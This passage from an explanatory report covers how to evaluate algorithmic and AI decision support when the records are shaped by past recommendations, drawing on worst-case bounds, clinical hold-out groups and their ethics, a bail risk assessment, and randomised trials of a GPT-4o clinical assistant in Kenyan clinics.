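The comparison is possible only if the hospital has kept the right records. Narita and Yata advise organisations to store the program's inputs, keep a version of the program they can rerun, and record every recommendation, even those that someone overrides. Many uses of AI would not leave such records. For example, a doctor describing a patient to a chatbot may mention the patient's frailty. If the hospital does not keep the conversation, the advice depends on information missing from the patient's file.

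### Bounds for everyone else

*DOLCE* (2025) describes two options for analysts whose data lack overlap. They can evaluate a different rule that stays close enough to past practice for the records to support an estimate. Or they can keep the original question and calculate the range of answers consistent with the records.

Suppose doctors always follow the program with the cut-off at 40, and patients' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Then 60% of patients get the drug, and 70% of those recover. A hospital wants to know what share would recover if everyone got it. Nobody knows how the other 40% would respond, but their recovery rate must lie between 0 and 1:

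0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × (0 to 1) = 0.42 to 0.82

The range is 0.4 wide because 40% of patients lack overlap.

To get a narrower range, Khan and colleagues assume that similar cases have similar outcomes:

|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

Here μ(x) is the average outcome on the drug for patients with recorded facts x, d is the distance between two patients' facts, and L limits how fast the average can change. Suppose that 70% of treated patients recover, whatever their score, and that L is half a percentage point of recovery per point of risk score. Patients who score 30 are 10 points below the cut-off, so between 65% and 75% of them would recover on the drug. For patients who score 0, the range is 50% to 90%. The average for all untreated patients is between 60% and 80%, so the overall recovery rate on the drug would be between 66% and 74%.

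An analyst could also assume that outcomes move in only one direction as risk scores rise, for example that patients with lower scores recover on the drug at least as often as patients with higher scores.

| Assumption about recovery on the drug | Recovery rate if everyone gets it |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| Changes by at most 1 percentage point per point of score | 62% to 78% |
| Changes by at most 0.5 percentage points per point of score | 66% to 74% |
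| Never lower for patients with lower scores | 70% to 82% |

All but the first of these ranges can be wrong. Suppose the drug harms low-risk patients, and the recovery rate falls by 1.5 percentage points for every point below the cut-off. On average, 40% of the untreated patients would then recover on the drug, and the overall rate would be 58%, below all three of the narrower ranges. The harm would not show up in the records, because it begins exactly where treatment stops.

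Records can sometimes show that an assumed value of L is too small for the cases with overlap. Khan and colleagues turned a public data set about yeast into a decision problem with a known answer. With L set to 2, their range contained the answer, give or take 0.01, in 86% of trials with 5,000 records but in only 10% of trials with 10,000. In most of the larger trials the method produced no range, because outcomes among cases with overlap already changed faster than L allowed. With L at 3 or more, the range contained the answer at least 97% of the time with 10,000 records. Outcomes may still change faster outside the cases with overlap, where the records can't test L.

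Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the result that would justify a decision and working out how smooth outcomes would have to be to guarantee it, rather than choosing one value of L in advance. If the hospital would give everyone the drug if at least 60% recovered, L could be as high as 1.25 percentage points per point of score. Doctors can then discuss whether recovery could plausibly change faster than that.

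They also tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site showed featured articles at random. They kept only the records that a more selective rule would have produced and used them to estimate the click rate under less selective rules. With L set to 1, the range was 73.5% narrower than with no assumption when 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap, and 91.5% narrower when 4.3% did. A model that simply extrapolated from the available records overestimated the click rate.

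Other researchers look for variation outside the rule. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in what users click on. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses records from other places, such as other hospitals or countries. Those records can help if the places follow different rules, but under an algorithmic monoculture the records would have the same gaps.

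### Changing a bail rule only when the worst case is acceptable

Someone choosing a rule may not need to know exactly how good each one is. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) look for changes to a fixed rule that would leave it no worse than it is now, even in the worst case.

*Man and machine* describes the Dane County bail trial as the first field trial of how an AI risk assessment affects judges' decisions. The data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen 948 of them. The assessment followed a fixed rule, so its recommendations lacked overlap, meaning that cases with the same inputs always received the same recommendation.

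The assessment includes a flag for people at raised risk of committing a violent crime before trial. A current violent offence adds two points, or three if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge and an earlier conviction add one each, and earlier violent convictions add one or two. Anyone with at least four points gets the flag. In the study, every assessment with five points was flagged, and none with three points was.

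The method divides the value of a possible new rule into two parts:

worst-case value = value where it agrees with the present rule + lowest possible value where it differs

The researchers can measure the first part. For the second, they use the worst result consistent with the data and their assumptions, then choose the rule with the highest total. The present rule has no second part, so they keep it unless another rule has a higher total even in the worst case. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are correct, and sampling error can still produce a mistake.

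For the flag, the researchers assumed that the effect of showing the assessment changes gradually with the number of points. To limit how fast it could change, they tripled the largest change in the estimated effect between neighbouring point totals. Without a flag, the effect on violent crime could change by at most 4.7 percentage points for each additional point on the assessment. With a flag, the limit was 130 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. The data were therefore informative about removing flags but not about adding them.

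The recommendation depended on how much worse a violent crime is than an unnecessary flag. If the crime is more than 1 but less than 11 times as bad, the method raises the threshold from four points to six, which removes 95% of flags. At 11 times or more, the threshold stays at four. This implies a worst case of roughly one extra violent crime for every 11 flags removed. Since a flag is only a warning to the judge, many people would probably put the ratio above 11 and keep the current rule. The calculation also used an 80% confidence level, which is less strict than the usual 95%.

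A flag matters mainly because it may lead the judge to require cash bail, which keeps people in jail if they cannot pay. When Ben-Michael and colleagues counted the harm of bail instead of the harm of the flag, they also had to allow for uncertainty about the judge's response. They found no safe way to improve how points were assigned unless they ignored sampling error. The assessment had only small effects on the judge's decisions and on defendants' behaviour, so the estimates from 1,891 cases were too noisy. *Triage Score* analyses a later randomised trial in Utah, which provides more data on the same assessment.

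The design of a rule affects how much anyone can learn from it later. No single fact about a person is enough to trigger the violence flag, so each risk factor appears both with and without a flag. If the effects of the factors simply add up, the researchers can work out what would happen under other point systems. The assessment also recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise, and a single high score for missing court or for reoffending is enough for a bail recommendation. As a result, no one in the trial with such a score got a recommendation for release. The method left this part of the assessment unchanged, except when the researchers set it to treat a violent crime as no worse than a bail recommendation.

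Caution can also mean missing improvements. In a constructed example with a known best rule, the safe rule raised the average outcome by 2.5%, while the best rule would have raised it by 4.2%. Khan and colleagues found that ranges calculated this way were 40–50% wider than their own, partly because the method must account for error in many possible rules at once.

If Dane County raised the threshold to six, people with four or five points would for the first time be assessed without being flagged, and researchers could compare them with similar people from earlier years. Another thousand cases with the threshold at four would not allow that comparison, just as the first 1,891 did not.

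## Withholding risk scores from a random group of patients

In about half of the Dane County cases, the judge saw no risk assessment, so the researchers could compare decisions made with and without it. A hospital could repeat this comparison for as long as it uses a risk score. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals do this and calculates how many patients should go without a score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether this would be ethical. Two researchers worked on both papers, so much of the case for clinical hold-out groups comes from a small group of people.

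### The procedure

1. Before doctors see any scores, the hospital randomly assigns each patient to the scored group or the hold-out group.
2. Doctors receive scores only for the scored group.
3. Doctors treat hold-out patients according to their own judgement, with all the same treatments available.
4. When the score needs updating, analysts train the new version only on the hold-out group.
5. Doctors use the new score, and the hospital draws a fresh hold-out group before the next update.

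Training on the hold-out group avoids the error that arises when treatment prompted by a score has helped prevent the events the score predicts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who had a score but no treatment cannot replace a hold-out group, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated. They recommend withholding scores shortly before each update, so that the new model is trained on recent patients.

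### What the two groups can show

Because chance decides which patients have a score, a difference in outcomes between the groups measures the effect of giving doctors the score compared with giving them no advice. That effect depends on whether doctors read the score, whether they act on it and whether the treatment works.

The CLOT trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested a model that predicts blood clots in children in hospital. Walker, French and colleagues (2022) set out the plan in *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk*. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* reports the results for 17,427 hospital stays. Clots developed in 0.9% of patients in the group with the model and 0.7% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The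 model was accurate, but doctors followed its recommendations to start preventive treatment only 25.8% of the time.

A hospital can also use a hold-out group to check the score's accuracy. It can calculate these patients' scores without showing them to anyone, then compare them with outcomes that the scores did not influence. The *PRERISK Study*, a trial of a score for pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), concealed the scores of a random half of its participants.

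Comparing the two groups does not show whether different advice would be better. Suppose the software recommends a drug for patients with a risk above 40%, and the hospital wonders whether 30% would be better. Patients with a risk of 35% get no recommendation in either group. Some of them get the drug anyway, but comparing them with the rest would bring back confounding. To compare the two thresholds, the hospital would have to recommend the drug for some of these patients and not for others.

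### How many patients to hold out

A larger hold-out group leaves more patients without a score, while a smaller one produces a worse score for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add up the two costs:

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

N is the number of patients between one update and the next, and n is the number held out. k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost when doctors have a score trained on n patients. A cost can be an adverse event, a sum of money or a mixture of the two. k₂(n) falls as n grows, but each additional patient lowers it by less than the one before.

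Suppose a group of hospitals treats 100,000 patients between updates to the risk score and counts only the events that a perfect score would have prevented. These events happen to 1% of patients treated without a score and to a share of 10/n of those treated with a score trained on n patients, which is 0.1% if n is 10,000.

| Patients held out | Events in the hold-out group | Events among everyone else | Total |
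|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 490 | 510 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 18,000 | 180 | 46 | 226 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 15 | 415 |

A score trained on 1,000 patients is no better than none, so the total is the same as if nobody had a score. When k₂(n) has the form c/n, as it does here with c = 10, the best size is

n = √(c × N / k₁) = √(10 × 100,000 / 0.01) = 10,000

Making the group 8,000 patients too small leads to 320 extra events, compared with 36 if it is 8,000 too large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise choosing a size at the higher end of the plausible range.

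The best size for the group without scores grows with the square root of the number of patients, so larger health systems can withhold scores from a smaller share. With 400,000 patients, the best size is 20,000, or 5% instead of 10%. A single hospital with 10,000 patients would have to withhold scores from about 3,200, nearly a third.

Holding patients out is worthwhile only if the score needs updating. If patients' risks don't change, keeping the old score is better. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that if risks keep changing unpredictably, hold-out groups lead to lower costs in large populations than keeping the old score or retraining on scored patients.

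Scotland's experience suggests a risk score can lose accuracy slowly. Its SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admission within a year, and the health service used one version from 2013 to 2023 without updating it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* found that a model trained on 2014 data was about as accurate in 2017 as in 2014. Even so, the service eventually wanted a better model and had no hold-out group to train it on, so the developers gave each patient the higher of the old score and the retrained one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who include some of those developers, say this tends to overestimate risk and would not work for repeated updates.

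### The pre-eclampsia calculation

The paper's clinical example is ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia. The researchers assume 80,000 pregnancies a year, an update to the score every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest risk. The best size for the hold-out group is then 12,684 women (90% interval 10,811 to 14,556), about 3% of the pregnancies in those five years. If the health service withheld the score from a random half of women, it would fill the group in about four months.

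The estimated risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% in the hold-out group and 2.034% among women with a score. Withholding the score would therefore lead to about 41 extra cases, out of 8,177 over the five years. The update makes up for these if the new score prevents more than one additional case per 9,400 pregnancies compared with the old one.

The exact size of the group matters little. A second estimation method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, and the 2023 preprint by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues gave 10,271 women and 8,172 cases.

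The estimated harm is less certain. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training. They also took the two risks from different populations. The risk for women without a score comes from a study in which 2.7% developed pre-eclampsia, while the risk for women with a score comes from data in which about 2.5% did. If both calculations used the lower rate, the risk without a score would be about 2.15%. Withholding the score would then cause about 15 extra cases instead of 41, and the best hold-out group would be larger.

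A group big enough for retraining may still be too small to show that the score works. With 12,684 women held out, the margin of error for the difference in risk is about 0.27 percentage points. That is slightly less than the published difference of 0.32 points but more than twice the adjusted difference of 0.12.

### Is it wrong to withhold a score that works?

Doctors usually justify randomised trials by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that equipoise cannot justify hold-out groups after a score's first deployment. If the score has been shown to improve care, there is no uncertainty, and if it makes no difference, there is no reason to use it. They defend hold-out groups because the score may become less accurate for everyone without them.

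Withholding scores puts some patients at risk for the sake of others. A woman who develops pre-eclampsia because her doctor had no score gains nothing from a better score next year, and her doctor has a duty to use whatever helps her now. Chislett and colleagues rule out hold-out groups for some scores, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Because a missed warning could be fatal, they call withholding this score a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent. They find a hold-out group much easier to defend for SPARRA, because family doctors have months to act and the score is only a small part of what those doctors consider.

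One reply is that a hospital cannot know that a proven benefit has lasted unless some patients go without the score. Treatments improve, patients change, and doctors may start to ignore alerts they used to follow. Many scores also never had a proven benefit. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* describes two trials of GRACE, a score for patients with acute heart disease, that enrolled 2,318 and 3,050 participants. Neither found better outcomes after 12 months when doctors used the score, but a third trial, of a heart failure score, did find a benefit.

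The strength of this reply depends on the evidence for the particular score. If nobody has compared patients with and without it, we don't know whether it helps, and a hold-out group is the trial that should have been run before the score was adopted. This applies to sepsis warnings too, since the case against withholding them rests on the assumption that they prevent deaths. If a good trial showed a large benefit last year, the mere possibility that the benefit has faded is a poor reason to withhold the score. A new treatment or a sharp fall in how often doctors follow the advice would be a better reason.

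Health systems sometimes test practices they already use. According to *Learning health systems in primary care*, NYU Langone Health in New York ran randomised trials of ten existing practices within a year to decide whether to continue or change them. The practices included flu vaccination prompts and appointment reminders, where a mistake does far less harm than a missed case of sepsis.

### Consent and fair selection

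Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the hold-out group. Selecting patients at random without asking them gives a representative group and does not systematically burden any part of the population. But patients may assume that their doctor is using every available tool, and they may lose trust in the health service if they find out otherwise.

Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but people who volunteer to go without a score probably differ from other patients. A model trained on their data may work poorly for groups that rarely volunteer. A hospital could instead ask patients to accept random assignment, as most trials do. The comparison between patients with and without scores would then be fair, though its results might not apply to people who refused.

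The third option is to withhold the score from whole hospitals or districts. Everyone in the same place gets the same care, but where people live determines whether they benefit. It is also statistically expensive:

effective number of patients = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients at the same hospital. If 20 hospitals hold out 500 patients each and ρ is only 0.01, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information on event rates as 1,670 patients chosen individually.

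Doctors in the UK do not need a patient's consent to use a risk score, but Chislett and colleagues argue that consent may be ethically necessary to withhold one, because withholding it mainly serves other people. *Learning health care systems* mentions a proposal to waive consent in some trials where both options are standard care. That proposal becomes harder to apply once nearly every doctor uses the score, because care without it is no longer standard. NYU Langone did not seek consent for the randomised reminder messages described in *Bridging the Gap*, but those patients lost nothing comparable to a risk score.

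Rotating the hold-out group would spread the burden without reducing it. With pre-eclampsia, rotation happens naturally because each update involves new pregnancies. For a score that doctors check repeatedly, such as SPARRA, the health service could withhold it from a different tenth of patients each year until everyone had taken a turn. Those who went without the score would later benefit from a better one. However, a patient who had a score last year may still be taking a drug prescribed because of it, so this year's records would not show that patient's risk without a score. A fixed group, like the accounts that Twitter kept on its chronological feed, avoids this problem but leaves the same people without the score for years.

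### Doctors who remember the score

Most doctors would see both scored and unscored patients, and they may apply what they learn from the first group to the second. Suppose a score lowers a complication rate from 10% to 6%, and doctors who use it also learn to spot high-risk patients without it. If the rate among unscored patients then falls to 8%, the hospital measures a benefit of 2 percentage points instead of 4. That correctly estimates what the hospital would lose at first by switching the score off, but the loss could grow if doctors forgot what they had learned.

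The opposite can happen if doctors come to depend on the score. If their unaided work gets worse and the rate among unscored patients rises to 12%, the measured benefit is 6 points, but 2 of those come from the doctors' lost skill. The Polish colonoscopy study raised this possibility. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, and tracking how well people work without AI after they have used it. A hospital would need results from before it introduced the score to tell whether its unscored patients were getting worse care than patients did then.

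Habits that doctors carry over from using the score can also spoil retraining. In the earlier sepsis example, doctors would probably learn within a year to treat patients with high lactate early even without a score. A model trained on the hold-out group would then rate high lactate as safe again. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they regard lasting new habits as an ordinary change in medical practice that the next score should reflect. But by rating high lactate as safe, the new score would give doctors a reason to stop treating these patients early.

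Assigning each doctor only scored or only unscored patients would reduce the problem, as long as doctors who changed groups did not keep their old habits. But doctors could still enter an unscored patient's details into a chatbot. If many did so, the hospital would be comparing its score with the chatbot's advice, and the two groups might receive similar treatment.

### Temporary trials, but no documented standing group

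No published account seems to describe a health system that routinely keeps a hold-out group for a clinical risk score. Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the method was "not yet standard". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that hold-out groups are difficult to implement, so other approaches rely on records the model has already influenced.

Health systems have temporarily withheld predictions. In a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions, Liang et al. (2025) tested SmartAlert, which predicts when repeating a blood test is unlikely to reveal anything new. Researchers at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia tested messages that used predicted mortality to encourage cancer doctors to discuss patients' wishes. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* reports that every four weeks, two more groups of clinics started receiving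 the messages. The comparison ended in the fifth period, when all eight groups had them.

Other projects randomise something close to a score. The American insurer Cigna used a risk score to find members whose kidney disease was likely to get worse. It then assigned 3,861 of them to extra support and 3,859 to a control group, according to *Economic and Clinical Outcomes Resulting From the Stage 4 Chronic Kidney Disease*. Because the score had selected everyone in both groups, this tested the support and not the score. NYU Langone has compared an existing vaccination alert with a revised one, so both groups in the trial had some form of alert. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* reports that later changes cut alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day without reducing vaccine orders.

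A hospital could also repeat a temporary trial at intervals. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes running a short randomised test after every set number of cases to check whether predictions are still changing outcomes. Patients and staff may find this easier to accept than a permanent hold-out group. But doctors would have been using the score until each test began, so the habits they had learned from it would be at their strongest.

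## Randomised trials of AI advice in clinics in Kenya and New York

A health service that has not yet given everyone an AI tool can compare care with and without it, and nobody has to give it up. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, did this twice in 2025. Clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no senior colleague to consult, treat most of its patients.

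Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light offers advice that the clinician can open, and a red light is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Clinicians can overrule any of the tool's advice. With an earlier version, they had to ask for feedback and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version, which both evaluations tested, runs automatically.

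### Two evaluations of one tool

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, a quality-improvement study of nearly 40,000 visits. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results exclude the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool. After that month, Penda coached them and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved.

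The second evaluation began four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing who had used the tool. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice.

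| | Quality-improvement study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Main outcome | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

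The adjusted odds ratio is below 1, which means fewer failures with the tool, whereas the raw percentages show more. This is probably because the two groups of clinicians were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 of the analysed patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where clinicians with the tool saw more of the patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

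### Fewer errors without a clear effect on patients

The first study measured clinicians' errors, and the second measured patients' outcomes. Most primary care patients recover even if their treatment was not ideal. In the first study, the tool prevented treatment errors in about 7 of every 100 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range.

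The trial was too small to detect such an effect. Its planners chose a sample size that could detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about statistical power and the similarity between patients of the same clinician, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients.

The two evaluations had consistent results where they measured similar things. In the trial, reviewers were more likely to rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when clinicians had the tool. In the first study, 3.8% of patients with AI-assisted clinicians said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered that question.

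Some of the measured improvement in care may also reflect better notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes and could copy its suggestions into them. A reviewer might therefore credit one clinician for advice that another also gave but did not write down. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. However, spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

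OpenAI funded the first study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis.

### What Penda kept by testing first

Penda tested the tool before everyone had it, so it could compare clinicians with and without the tool in the same clinics and months, rather than having to rely on a before-and-after comparison.

In the first study, Penda also ran the tool on the other group's visits in "shadow mode", which recorded its advice without showing it to the clinicians. By the end, 20% of visits in the group with the tool still had an unresolved red warning, compared with 40% in the other group. Without shadow mode, Penda would have known only the 20% figure.

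Shadow mode also showed how withholding the tool may have harmed patients. In three safety incidents, including the death of a young adult with chest pain, the hidden warnings might have prevented the lapses if clinicians had seen and followed them. But an infant in the group with the tool died after red warnings, which the clinician may not have noticed.

Like a hold-out group, the unaided clinicians cannot show whether different advice would work better. Reviewers examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial and found that clinicians with the tool had followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Their actions therefore varied plenty, but comparisons of the outcomes are likely to be confounded.

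The trial's control clinicians may already have learned from the tool. The first study took place in almost the same clinics with a similar number of clinicians, so many of the control group had probably used the tool for weeks. During that study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, but stayed at 45–50% among the rest. If clinicians retained what they had learned after losing access, the trial would underestimate the difference between having the tool and never having had it.

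### Quick tests of alerts in New York

NYU Langone Health tests smaller changes much faster. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* that the number of alerts in its record system had grown from 13 to 117 in five years. The alerts they tested were simple reminders, but a hospital could test AI advice in the same way.

One alert prompted nurses to order flu vaccines. Some nurses wrongly believed they needed a doctor's signature, so the team wrote a version saying they didn't need one. For about five weeks, the record system randomly assigned 4,064 patients to the old or the new wording. The old alert appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

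This failure led the team to look more closely at how the alert worked. Nurses who dismissed it did not realise it would return the next time they filed patient data. The team removed the dismiss button, and the rate fell to 8.4. It then turned the alert off in unsuitable units and let nurses postpone it, which brought the rate down to 7.3.

The large drop therefore comes from comparing results before and after the changes, not from the randomised test. The team decided against another trial because it was confident the changes would help and did not want to make nurses wait. The drop is too large and too closely tied to the changes for chance to plausibly explain it.

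The effect on vaccination is harder to judge. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* states that vaccination orders did not fall. The original paper reports a related measure, vaccination compliance at discharge, which was 90.8% during the randomised test, 87.7% after the first change and 89.0% after the second. These periods fell at different times of year, so the small decline may be unrelated to the alert; a simultaneous control group could have shown whether it was.

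The team also tested different messages and images in an alert about helping patients to stop smoking. Three rounds found no significant differences. But the team assigned whole practices to each version, so the first round's estimates were imprecise despite nearly 27,000 alerts. The odds of acting on the financial message could have been from about half to 1.7 times those for the message about the institution's priorities.

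Such tests can show which wording, picture or timing gets more staff to respond. They take little extra work because the record system assigns the versions and already records the response, and a round takes about a month. These tests did not compare an alert with no alert, and they measured alerts and clinicians' responses, not whether fewer patients caught flu or smoked. Because the flu test randomised patients, the same nurse could see both versions on the same day, and one may have affected how the nurse responded to the other.

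### When advice on one case affects the next

The same problem arises when a trial gives people advice on only some of their cases, as the Dane County bail trial did. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows how such a trial could underestimate or overestimate the effect of giving advice on every case.

In one of their models, people take advice more seriously if they see it more often:

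chance of following the advice = b + a × (share of cases with advice)

This is the chance that a judge who would have decided differently follows the advice. That chance is b for someone who has rarely seen advice, and a is how much it increases for someone who sees advice in every case. In another model, people tire of high-risk warnings, so the chance falls as warnings become more common.

The table gives an invented example in which the advice recommends cash bail 30 percentage points more often than the judge would choose it alone. In the first row, b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. In the second row, half of all assessments are high-risk warnings. The chance starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.4 times the share of cases with such a warning.

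| How the judge changes | Increase in cash bail with advice, trial covering half of cases | Increase with advice on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Follows advice more as it becomes familiar | 12 points | 18 points |
| Follows advice less as warnings pile up | 15 points | 12 points |

Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how the advice was divided among judges altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for some groups of defendants but made little difference for others. The simulated judges behaved as the researchers assumed, so this does not show that the real judge behaved this way. An earlier analysis of the trial found no significant spillover between cases. But Raji and Liu point out that its test varied only the order in which cases had advice, so it could miss spillover in a judge whose attitude had already adjusted to seeing advice half the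 time.

Trials can avoid much of this problem by giving each clinician advice on every case or on none, as Penda did. This makes the results less precise, as does using whole hospitals as hold-out groups. Under the planners' assumptions, the 9,347 patients in the Penda trial's main analysis provided about as much information as 6,200 patients randomised individually. Colleagues can also still influence each other. One clinician in the first study thought better notes had produced "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

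### Measuring how people change with use

Even if each clinician always or never has the tool, a single average can hide changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects at each point in time. Here is how that might work with invented results from the sixth month of a trial:

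| Clinician's experience with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Has it today for the first time | 78% |
| Has had it for all six months | 74% |
| Had it until today | 66% |

The global effect is the 4-point gain from always having the tool rather than never having it. The immediate effect is the 8-point gain from using it for the first time. The habituation effect is a 4-point drop for long-term users relative to first-time users, perhaps because long-term users have begun to trust the tool too much or ignore it. The skilling effect is a 4-point drop for people who have just lost the tool relative to people who never had it. The Polish colonoscopy study was an attempt to measure something similar, but it had no group of doctors who never received the tool.

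Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four. Some people always have the tool and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different, randomly chosen times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times.

This takes many participants, because a trial with T periods needs at least 2T groups. With 12 weekly periods, Penda could have split its 103 clinicians into 24 equal groups of about four. Each group would have seen about 30 trial patients a week and could expect less than one treatment failure among them. Three monthly periods would give six groups of about 17 clinicians, with around 10 failures per group each month. That is still too few for a precise comparison, so a trial of this size would have to rely on a more common outcome, such as errors.

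In simulations where people came to rely on the advice more over time, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising each case if the habit was strong, and 3,700 if it was weak. With fewer participants, the design's extra noise outweighed its reduction in bias. However, randomising each case cannot measure the other three effects without further assumptions.

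Wang and Baiocchi assume that the tool gives one definite recommendation, stays the same throughout and does not adapt to its user. Chatbots often meet none of these conditions. Some participants must also give up a tool after getting used to it, which many of METR's programmers were unwilling to do.

### Reusing a trial for a newer model

Penda designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably perform better. Their paper appeared in June 2026, eleven months after enrolment ended. If every new model needed a trial on this timescale, the evidence would always be out of date.

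Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how data from an old trial can put limits on the effect of a new model. They consider trials that randomly assign groups of clinicians to different models or to none, and make four main assumptions:

- A model affects patients only through its output for each patient and its overall performance, which influences how much clinicians trust it.
- If two models give the same output for a patient, the one with better overall performance does not lead to a worse outcome.
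- When a model gives no alert, clinicians act as they would without a model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

A hypothetical trial tests a tool that issues an alert when a patient's predicted risk is above 40%, with a control group that gets no alerts.

| Predicted risk | Share of patients | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
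| Below 30% | 70% | 95% | not observed |
| 30–40% | 10% | 85% | not observed |
| 40–50% | 10% | 80% | 86% |
| Above 50% | 10% | 60% | 70% |

Overall survival is 89.0% without the tool and 90.6% with it. The hospital is considering raising the threshold to 50%, which reduces false alarms and improves performance on the hospital's own measure. The control group shows what happens to patients at 40–50% without alerts. Patients above 50% would do at least as well as before, because clinicians would trust the alerts at least as much. Overall survival would therefore be between 90.0% and 93.0%, which is better than with no tool but could be slightly worse than with the old threshold.

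Lowering the threshold to 30% is harder to evaluate because no patient at 30–40% received an alert in the trial. Even if overall performance stayed the same, survival in that group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and overall survival could be from 82.1% to 92.1%. If performance got worse, clinicians might also stop responding to the other alerts, and the lower limit on overall survival would drop to 66.5%. These limits are very cautious. If performance stayed the same and the hospital could assume that an alert never harms the patient, the range for overall survival would narrow to 90.6–92.1%.

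Chen and Oberst recommend testing several reasonable models in the same trial. This covers more combinations of patients and outputs, and it allows some checks on the assumptions. If two models give the same output for the same patients, but those patients do worse with the better-performing model, the second assumption is false.

Greater accuracy alone is a poor reason to switch models. In one simulation, a new model makes correct predictions for 62.5% of patients and another does so for 47.5%, but survival is 48% with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate model issues alerts for the sickest patients, whom an alert helps little, perhaps because clinicians are already watching them closely. The less accurate model issues alerts for patients who benefit more.

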